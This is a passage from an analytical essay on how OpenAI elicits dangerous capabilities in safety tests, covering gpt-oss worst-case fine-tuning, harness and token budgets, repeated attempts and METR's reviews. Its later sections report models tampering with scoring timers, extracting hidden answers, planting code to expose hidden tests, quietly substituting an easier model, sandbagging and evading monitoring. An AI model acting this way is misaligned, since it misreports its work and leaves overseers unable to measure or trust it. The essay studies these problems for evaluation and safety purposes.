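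Version 2 makes it easy for such a model to go unnoticed. According to a footnote, once OpenAI has ruled a model below High, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions it fine-tunes from that model, unless it has reason to believe that ability has increased significantly. But if nobody fine-tuned the original model for the test, its score is poor evidence of what a specialized version can do, and the exception depends on someone noticing the increase.

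The problem is most serious for AI self-improvement, where the High threshold concerns how much a model speeds up OpenAI's own researchers. Those researchers have the weights, data and skill to train a model for their work, and a strong incentive to do so. OpenAI's own principle is that a test should match the access people have to the model, so OpenAI should measure self-improvement with a version specialized for AI research.

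Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, is also a risk whether or not users can retrain the model, because the risk comes from the model itself. In version 2, OpenAI says it might respond to sandbagging with an elicitation approach that overcomes it. The experiments on password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning is a leading candidate for this approach, especially on tasks where prompting fails. A company that fine-tunes only the models it plans to release for download would lack this check on its other models.

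OpenAI could address these objections without returning to the beta's full promise. It could fine-tune a hosted model when the model's scores come close to a threshold, when there are signs of sandbagging, or when OpenAI has already built a specialized version for other reasons. The o3 release would have met the first condition. OpenAI considered its models close to High in biology, so even a modest gain from training could have changed what it concluded about a stolen copy.

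## OpenAI's worst-case training of its open-weight model

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards later. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, in line with version 2 of its framework.

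Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The experiment is the clearest public case of OpenAI running the kind of test that Adler and other critics had asked for.

### How OpenAI trained the model

The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attack, they trained a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

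OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. OpenAI then trained this helpful-only model separately for each of the two fields.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it a mixture of public and private biology questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

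OpenAI trained the model to hack on 264 challenges, giving it a terminal, standard attack tools and a web browser. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so OpenAI blocked the sites that carried them, along with any page containing the hidden text the model had to find. It kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

OpenAI did no worst-case training for AI self-improvement, the third category in its Preparedness Framework. It considered gpt-oss far from the High threshold in that category, and thought a little more training was unlikely to help much because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. That may be right, but OpenAI didn't test it.

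### What each step added in biology

OpenAI published the main biology scores as charts. Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a third-party summary of the paper, lists their values, so readers can separate the effect of each step. OpenAI had used three of the four tests before. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, has 52 questions about laboratory procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that can't be found online.

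| Version of the model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA, open-ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before the extra training | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Refusals removed | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| The same, with biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
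| *Points added by the last step* | *0.3* | *4.6* | *2.6* | *1.1* |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Expert score used for comparison | 80% | 20% | 54% | 36.4% |

The biology training added less than 5 points on every test. On TroubleshootingBench, the gain amounted to about half a question. On ProtocolQA, it amounted to about three questions out of 108, even though the researchers had built training data specifically to address the model's weakness on that test.

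Removing refusals made by far the largest difference, and it did so on the long-form threat questions, which the original model had refused to answer. But the resulting helpful-only model scored 4 points lower than the original on ProtocolQA. Most of the gain from the later steps only recovered that loss, and the final score was 1.7 points higher than the original model's.

Browsing helped most on the tacit knowledge test, where it added 8.4 points. The researchers trained the model to browse better, so part of the gain from browsing could also count as a gain from task-specific training. If all of it counts, task-specific training added 8.7, 9.0, 5.7 and 2.0 points to the helpful-only model's scores, in the order of the table.

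SecureBio also helped OpenAI run four of SecureBio's own biology tests. According to Papernotes' figures, the biology training changed each score by at most 2 points, and three of the four fell slightly. Anything the model learned from the extra data was of little use on these outside tests.

These results favor OpenAI only on how much an evaluator misses by stopping at a helpful-only model with good tools. Training on the dangerous task itself, the step critics most wanted, added the least. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and OpenAI had already done both when it tested o3, a hosted model.

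The critics' argument still applies to close cases, where 4 or 5 points could decide a ruling. A small gain can also result from poor training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and did not fully cover the relevant skills.

### Hacking

Training improved the model's hacking even less. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on these challenges. OpenAI gave no score for the collegiate challenges because it had trained the model on them.

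Removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web had helped in biology, but couldn't help with hacking. The original model never refused a hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

The researchers also trained the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and they had gpt-oss propose several options for each next step and choose the best. No method added more than 4 points.

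They also estimated what an attacker could gain from persistence. They modeled the chance of solving a challenge at least once in *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble each other. In a made-up example, a model has a 10% chance per attempt and makes 12 attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the chance of at least one success is 72%. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the chance is about 31%. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results and found that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this would deter attackers who had to avoid detection on a live system. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts offline, for example when searching open-source code for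 flaws.

The hardest test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model had to carry out a whole attack. OpenAI used five scenarios, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% without help, including o3 and the trained gpt-oss. OpenAI implies in its paper that some models succeeded when given a rough plan, but reports in the model card that none did.

The zeros are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't run such an attack in August 2025, but poor evidence about the effect of training, because a model can improve a good deal and still fail every scenario. The researchers had trained it on short challenges, not on ranges. Many of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking knowledge. The researchers thought this partly explained why more hacking practice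 hadn't helped, since the model had already had extensive general training in using tools. A critic could answer that a better harness might prevent these failures.

### The ruling and the comparison with other open models

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI's main comparison was with o3, which it had already ruled below High. The trained model did worse than o3 on nearly everything. (The paper puts it one point ahead on tacit knowledge, but the model card has o3 in front.)

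The gap between the trained model and the experts varies greatly by test. On ProtocolQA, the model was about 26 points below the expert score, and no single step of the training had added more than about 3 points, so an attacker would need a far better method to close the gap. On tacit knowledge, it was only about 4 points below, and browsing alone had added about twice that. On the long-form questions, it scored more than three times the experts' 20%. The ruling in biology therefore depends heavily on the two troubleshooting tests.

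OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers something they couldn't already get. The trained gpt-oss beat all three on every test in the table except the long-form questions, where it came third. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where it scored 25.7% and the best of the others scored 18.4%. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public, without substantially advancing them.

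The researchers gave gpt-oss a browser and special training but tested the other three models without either. With the same treatment, those models would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss's lead would have been smaller, so the uneven comparison strengthens the conclusion.

### METR's review

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an earlier model that OpenAI had trained in the same way. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour session.

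OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve the elicitation or add tests. The recommendations also had to be feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The time limit excluded the most expensive improvements, such as a large new dataset written by experts, so the review can't show how much those would have added.

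METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, probably because it considered one only partly addressed.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

Some of the recommendations that OpenAI adopted changed the experiment substantially. For example, METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the procedures with inserted errors. METR had focused on ProtocolQA because o3 exceeded the expert scores on the three other biology tests it considered. The test had to be sound if a model's rating could depend on it alone.

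METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models, blocking o3 from websites that might contain the answers. The helpful-only o3 with browsing had beaten the median expert's 42% in April, but it scored 39.2% in the gpt-oss results. At least some of its earlier lead may have come from looking up answers.

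METR judged that OpenAI had fully implemented five of the six urgent items and partly addressed the last, a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR hoped OpenAI would open them to outside scrutiny in future.

METR therefore approved of most changes to the method, but did not endorse the ruling. Its review was also subject to a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

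OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from its reviewers and acted on 11. It explained why it had declined three that reviewers considered urgent. One was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best answer in every test. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. Its results partly support that expectation, since taking the most common of many answers did not raise the score on the tacit knowledge test, the only biology test for which it published such results.

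### Was it really the worst case?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's Eric Wallace said the team did the work to get a rough "upper bound" on the harm that adversaries could do. But in the model card's section on hacking challenges, OpenAI repeated its usual warning that the results were probably lower bounds.

The two descriptions are compatible if the upper bound applies only to an attacker with a few million dollars and the methods of mid-2025. That attacker might do no better than OpenAI's own staff, who had some of the best training software in the world, but a later attacker with better methods could surpass them. This matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one because OpenAI can't recall gpt-oss, so the margin in the original ruling has to cover every later improvement in fine-tuning.

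The attacker might also give the model knowledge that it lacks. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might raise the scores more than reinforcement learning did. To partly address this, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so an attacker may gain little by restoring the halved data. The comparison is less informative about the most hazardous documents, which OpenAI had removed altogether.

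Another objection is that judging a release by what it adds to existing models can miss a gradual rise in risk. Ten developers in turn could each truthfully report that their model was only slightly more capable than the last one, and the tenth model could still reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. For gpt-oss, that assessment depends on the biology tests, most of which are harmless substitutes for the real task, and on the earlier judgment that o3 was below High. If that judgment was wrong, a model slightly weaker than o3 isn't necessarily safe.

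### What the study says about hosted models

The transcripts METR received in the review were from o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. So OpenAI had trained a hosted model for dangerous tasks, at least as a trial, within about four months of dropping its general promise to do so. The published paper includes o4-mini only with its refusals trained away. The results of its full training for dangerous tasks would have most directly answered the critics' question about hosted models.

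The gpt-oss results allow a rough estimate of how o3 would have scored after the same training. o3's scores in the table already include browsing and the removal of refusals, so only the biology training is missing. If that had added as much to o3's scores as it did to gpt-oss's, o3 would have scored about 77% on tacit knowledge, 42% on ProtocolQA and 33% on TroubleshootingBench, all still below the expert scores. This is some evidence that the biology training wouldn't have changed OpenAI's ruling on o3, though OpenAI didn't publish such a test.

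The estimate assumes that a larger model gains about as much from the same training as a smaller one, which a single experiment cannot confirm. It is also least reliable for the older models that first prompted the complaint. Wallace and colleagues explain the small gains in hacking partly by the extensive training gpt-oss had already received in using tools. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models were often worse at using tools, so a model like o3-mini, which made faulty tool calls, might have gained much more.

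The cybersecurity results quickly became dated. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that performance on hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. These figures may not be comparable with the gpt-oss scores, since OpenAI may have used different challenges or settings. But the 49-point rise in three months is far larger than any gain the researchers achieved by fine-tuning gpt-oss.

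Open-weight models have improved too. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in 2025 that they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that they may not match the latest gains by leading models. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and gpt-oss had none in the unaided scenarios. A model that can already complete parts of an attack on a cyber range would provide some. Training for hacking could therefore add much more to a 2026 model than it added to gpt-oss, but testers would have to repeat the experiment on one to find out.

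## Choosing the tools, harness and budget

A language model only produces text, so its harness has to turn some of that text into commands, run them and return the results. OpenAI's tests of o1 show how much a score can depend on this software alone.

OpenAI ran its lab-assistant tasks in harnesses of its own and in a web-browser harness from Ranger, a software-testing company. The safety-trained versions had these success rates:

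| Model | Ebola genome search, OpenAI's harness | Ebola genome search, browser harness | DNA order, OpenAI's harness | DNA order, browser harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The smaller o1-mini ordered the DNA every time with Ranger's harness but never with OpenAI's. On the genome search, o1 and o1-preview did far better with OpenAI's harness. Testers with only one of these harnesses would have missed an ability completely.

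GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, also ordered the DNA every time in the browser, while o1 failed with both harnesses. o1 is unlikely to have lacked the knowledge to place an order that GPT-4 Turbo could place, so its score of zero probably reflects a poor fit with the harness. OpenAI concluded that its models couldn't yet automate this kind of work. That may be right for the work as a whole, but the score is weak evidence of what o1 can do.

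### Longer runs

Testers usually count a model's budget in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the tokens run out halfway through an attack, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was making progress.

Britain's AI Security Institute raised the token budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's 2026 playbook. If that is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 stages of an attack on the smaller budget would complete up to about 16 on the larger one. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the institute hadn't found the limit.

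Testers have more reason to economize than attackers do. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt costs $50 on the smaller budget and $500 on the larger one. The extra $450 would matter little to an attacker with one valuable target, but a tester who runs 100 tasks 12 times each would pay $600,000 instead of $60,000.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators also consider the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts at $500 each costs $25,000 per success. That is a small sum for a criminal group that expects to steal millions, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

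The record of a long attack can also outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once. A simple harness might then drop the oldest part, including a password that the model found early on. Some harnesses use compaction, which preserves the information the model still needs as the record grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction, and concluded that a harness without it would under-elicit some models.

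### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the formula that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss reduces to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

| Chance per attempt | At least once in 10 attempts | At least once in 100 attempts |
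|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Testers can't apply this formula to a model's average score, because some tasks are much easier for it than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was therefore around 50%. Ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks if it had a 50% chance on each, but if it had no chance on a third of them, no number of attempts could take it past about two-thirds.

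A model that fails every attempt at a task may still have a small chance of succeeding at it. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all six about 53% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore have been able to complete some of the tasks it failed every time.

As with the Pro versions, extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. That is easy in a hacking challenge, but a novice following laboratory advice can't check ten different answers as easily.

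For several multiple-choice tests, OpenAI instead took the most common of 32 answers. Suppose a question has five options, and a model picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. The right answer will usually win the vote, so the model gets credit for a question it would miss 60% of the time in a single attempt. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes failure more likely.

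### METR's test of o1

Before o1's release, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of the model on multi-step tasks in virtual environments. In a simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in that harness. METR then adapted the harness for o1, partly by having the model choose each step from six options. With these changes, o1 beat Claude's score and did about as well as humans who had two hours per attempt.

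The comparison with Claude was uneven, since Claude's score came from the simple harness. Comparing o1's own two results is more informative. The first suggested that o1 was weaker than a model already on the market, and modest changes to the software around o1 reversed that impression.

METR didn't consider even the second result a good upper bound, for reasons that OpenAI included in the o1 system card. METR's early work on the harness had raised performance significantly, and METR judged about 70% of the remaining failures likely spurious. The model had also solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve. In that family of tasks, a model has to work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing and experimenting.

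METR also didn't know which formats OpenAI had used to train o1 to call tools. A model trained to write commands in one format may make mistakes in another, and an outside tester can only find the right one by trial and error. Of the possible causes of under-elicitation in this test, this was probably the easiest to remove, because OpenAI had the information and could have shared it with little effort.

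"Spurious" is a broad category, and some of the 70% of failures it covers would take more than a small change to fix. If only half of the spurious failures became successes, the model in the earlier example, which solves 40% of its tasks, would score 61% instead of 82%, which is still a gain of 21 points.

METR's experience lends some support to Mowshowitz's complaint that o1's scores were too low even for an unfinished checkpoint, since OpenAI also tested o1 with some basic harnesses. For tasks on acquiring resources, such as setting up a server, it used a simple harness written for o1-preview and o1-mini. For software problems, it used an open-source harness called Agentless because o1 didn't support tools for running code or editing files. OpenAI acknowledged that a better harness would probably raise o1's score on those problems.

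### OpenAI's set-ups for o1 and o3

OpenAI gave its models more chances on some tests than on others.

| Test | Tools and help | Attempts and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, o1 | Linux machine with attack tools, up to 60 rounds of tool use | Solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds |
| Hacking challenges, o3 | Similar machine, no web browsing | 16 runs, reported as pass@12 |
| Cyber range, o3 | The goal and a login key, alone or with a rough plan | 30 or 16 runs, reported as pass@12 |
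| Cyber range with solver code, o3 | Part of the code needed for the attack | pass@1 |
| Job-interview coding problems, o1 | Tests for checking the answer | pass@128 |
| Machine-learning competitions, o1 | Computing power and 24 hours | pass@1 and pass@10 |
| Software problems, o3 | Internal harness for editing and debugging files | Average of 4 single attempts |
| Replicating AI research papers, o3 | High reasoning effort, no web browsing | pass@1 |

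OpenAI gave o3 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, which is fairly generous, but did not state a limit on rounds or tokens in the o3 system card. It wrote that it took pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" without explaining how it chose that set. It attributed the jump in scores since o1 to better tool use and an ability to use long runs, both of which depend heavily on the harness and the budget.

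OpenAI reported only results without web browsing for these challenges because the solutions are online. This also removes a tool that any attacker would have. Blocking only the sites with solutions, as OpenAI did a few months later for gpt-oss, is a better compromise.

On the cyber range, OpenAI varied the amount of help to see what the models were missing. None completed either of the range's two scenarios unaided or with a rough plan. When they had part of the attack code as well as the plan, o3 and o4-mini completed both with fairly high accuracy. Older models sometimes failed to read the code properly.

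A model can fail every attempt in a test and still have a meaningful chance of success. OpenAI ran the harder scenario, an attack on an online retailer, 30 times in each configuration. A model with a 9.5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 about one time in twenty, yet it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. OpenAI tested several versions of o3 and o4-mini and all of them failed, so their real chances were probably much lower than 9.5%.

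OpenAI's record of intermediate milestones is stronger evidence. In the retailer scenario, the unaided models didn't get very far, so a few more attempts would probably not have been enough. In the easier scenario, o4-mini without help reached every milestone OpenAI tracked and failed only at the final exploit. Both results appear as zero in the main score, but a better harness might have turned the second into a success.

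The result with attack code is harder to interpret. A skilled attacker could write the missing code and have o3 carry out the rest. But someone able to write that code already has much of the skill the attack requires, so o3 would save them labor more than it would add to their ability.

OpenAI sometimes published a low score after identifying a fixable cause. One of its self-improvement tests asks models to choose the best of several proposals for fixing a software problem. The o4-mini models did poorly because they didn't follow the format for submitting an answer, and OpenAI wrote that further elicitation might improve the result. A formatting error is among the easiest problems to fix before publishing a score, though fixing it may not have changed OpenAI's ruling on self-improvement, because o4-mini was also weak on other open-ended tasks.

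### Single attempts at AI research

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. He argued that people doing real work often get many attempts, or can easily pick the best of several outputs.

This was a fair description of most of the o3 card. OpenAI ran some research and software tasks several times but averaged the results, which makes a score more precise but doesn't count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The o1 card had included a pass@10 score for machine-learning competitions, but OpenAI left that test out of the o3 card.

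A single-attempt score can leave a model's success rate over repeated attempts very uncertain, as one of the o3 tests shows. OpenAI asked o3 to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI engineers, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Ten attempts per task would solve 99.7% of the tasks if o3 had a 44% chance on each one, but still only 44% if it always solved the same tasks and never any others. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and it can't be calculated from the published score.

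OpenAI said it used single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, its set of real software problems, because the model can't see the tests that decide whether its solution works, just as a real engineer doesn't know them in advance. In the interview problems, the tests were part of the question, so a model could check 128 answers and submit one that passed. The distinction is sensible, because an engineer who has to read ten proposed changes to find the one that works may save no time.

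That reason doesn't apply to all AI research. When a researcher wants a program to run faster or a model to make fewer errors, a computer can measure each attempt and keep the best. For such tasks, pass@10 is closer to how OpenAI's researchers could use the model.

Anthropic once gave another reason for allowing ten attempts, which Stein-Perlman quotes with approval. It expected that a model passing a task 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to pass much more often. On this view, pass@10 also roughly forecasts what better elicitation will soon achieve, which helps testers estimate the elicitation gap.

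His examples of how large the gap can be come from other companies:

| Company | Test | Company's score | Score with better elicitation or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, by other researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Its only AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72, by DeepMind |
| Anthropic | Part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51, by METR |

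Google DeepMind's score rose when the company recalculated it to allow for multiple attempts. Anthropic's figures are for Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic scored the next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, which was 0.03 higher than its score for Sonnet 3.6. But the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and some of the difference may have an innocent explanation.

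Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. He accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but objects that Meta ruled out a danger using a test that couldn't support that conclusion. The examples show that competent companies can miss most of a model's ability, but not how much OpenAI missed with o3. According to its system card, o3 scored 18% on replicating research papers, below the older o1's 23%, which raises the possibility that OpenAI missed some of o3's ability. OpenAI didn't explain the lower score.

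### OpenAI's 2026 standard for harnesses

By May 2026, OpenAI had adopted much of the critics' position. In its playbook, OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure and tells evaluators to describe a result as a lower bound when more effort is still raising the score.

OpenAI also separates two uses of a score. To compare models, a tester should give them the same tasks, budget and harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses. To find out what one model can do, the tester should use the strongest credible set-up for that model. One score often can't do both. For example, METR's simple harness gave o1 and Claude similar conditions, but it badly understated what o1 could do.

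OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, which users are likely to have. Evaluators can also build a better harness. Codex presumably suits the way OpenAI trains its models to use tools, so using it should prevent some of the trouble METR had with o1. The baseline also sets a realistic minimum for misuse, since attackers can use Codex too. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used Codex to build a custom harness that kept a jailbreak working across a long series of requests.

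According to the playbook, a good report should give the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time and cost, the harness, and the reasons for thinking the set-up supports the claim. By this standard, the o1 and o3 system cards are incomplete. OpenAI described the tools and the number of attempts for many tests, but rarely the tokens or the cost, and it didn't show whether a larger budget would have raised the scores.

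Six weeks after the playbook, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. The curves are useful because readers can see whether performance is still rising at the highest setting, in which case the last score isn't the model's limit.

But reasoning effort is only one part of the budget, and a model that has stopped gaining from more reasoning may still gain from a better harness or a second attempt. OpenAI ruled GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity after tests in which the models couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Such attacks involve long runs with many tools, where the harness and the token limit matter most, so a curve for reasoning effort alone can't support such a ruling.

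OpenAI has more clearly improved how it equips outside testers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it gave METR the model's raw reasoning, the final checkpoint, a version without refusals, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. For o1, METR did not even have the tool formats.

In its September 2026 Critical ruling on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged the role of the harness. Its *Safety overview* describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access."

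A harness can also improve after a model's release. Later that month, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots," a set of always-on agents that run on the same model. A negative ruling based on the tools available at launch has to allow for later products like this, including those OpenAI is about to release.

### Successes that come from cheating

Better harnesses and larger budgets also give a model more opportunities to cheat. In METR's tests of o3, about 1% of all attempts involved reward hacking, or getting credit by exploiting the task or the scoring. The rate was much higher on some tasks. When the task was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record a tiny running time.

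OpenAI found a milder version of the problem in its own tests of o1. Automatic graders sometimes passed a model's server setup, but staff who read the records found major parts missing. In several runs, the model had quietly installed an easier AI model than the one the task required. OpenAI didn't count these as successes.

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long human experts take, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Cheating can badly distort this figure, as it did for GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 on review.

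With GPT-5.6 Sol, the distortion was so large that METR (2026) considered none of its estimates robust. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
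|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can make a ruling about danger less cautious, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. If Sol could have solved some of those tasks properly, the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the two higher estimates.

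The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Changing the instructions may also help, since METR believes that task wording and harness prompts affect how often a model cheats. Both take time, and METR's whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR first adjusts its harness on a small set of practice tasks, then makes about 1,000 runs on a separate set. It searches these runs for cheating with software and by hand, has several people review the suspicious ones, and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

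METR still concluded that Sol didn't reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers a model's score, and a better harness may not reveal it. Testers can supply a tool that a model couldn't find, but a deliberate failure may look like an ordinary mistake. METR noticed no signs of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged that it wouldn't necessarily be visible there.

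Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes underperformed deliberately in an artificial scenario, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would encourage this. Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 for this behavior by suggesting to it that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third.

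Those scores leave almost no room for hidden ability on Apollo's questions. But OpenAI reports that Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of the samples, found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. A model that recognizes a test for sandbagging might answer honestly there and still hold back elsewhere. The results don't indicate that GPT-5.5 did so, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves in a test it doesn't recognize.

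Both Apollo and METR depend on the model's written reasoning for checks of this kind. METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol as well. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

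OpenAI's results for Astra give this worry some support. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is substantially harder to monitor. When researchers deliberately pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes underperformed strategically without being caught. Because the researchers provoked this behavior, the result doesn't show that Astra holds back in ordinary capability tests, but it does mean that an absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence against sandbagging for Astra than it was for earlier models.

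## Turning scores into a threshold ruling

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, its first model under version 2 of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group had ruled it below the High threshold in all three categories. OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, and o3 had solved 59% of the professional hacking challenges.

### Why o3 was below High

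OpenAI reported four biology tests. On two of them, it gave a lower and a higher score for human experts, and in April o3's best version scored between those values.

| Test | Lower human score | Higher human score | o3's best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (an expert at the 80th percentile) | 80% (experts' consensus) | Between them |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% (median expert) | 54% (experts' consensus) | Between them |
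| Virology troubleshooting with images | 40% (average) | Not given | Above the average |
| Long-form threat questions | Not given | Not given | Above 20% at every stage of making a threat |

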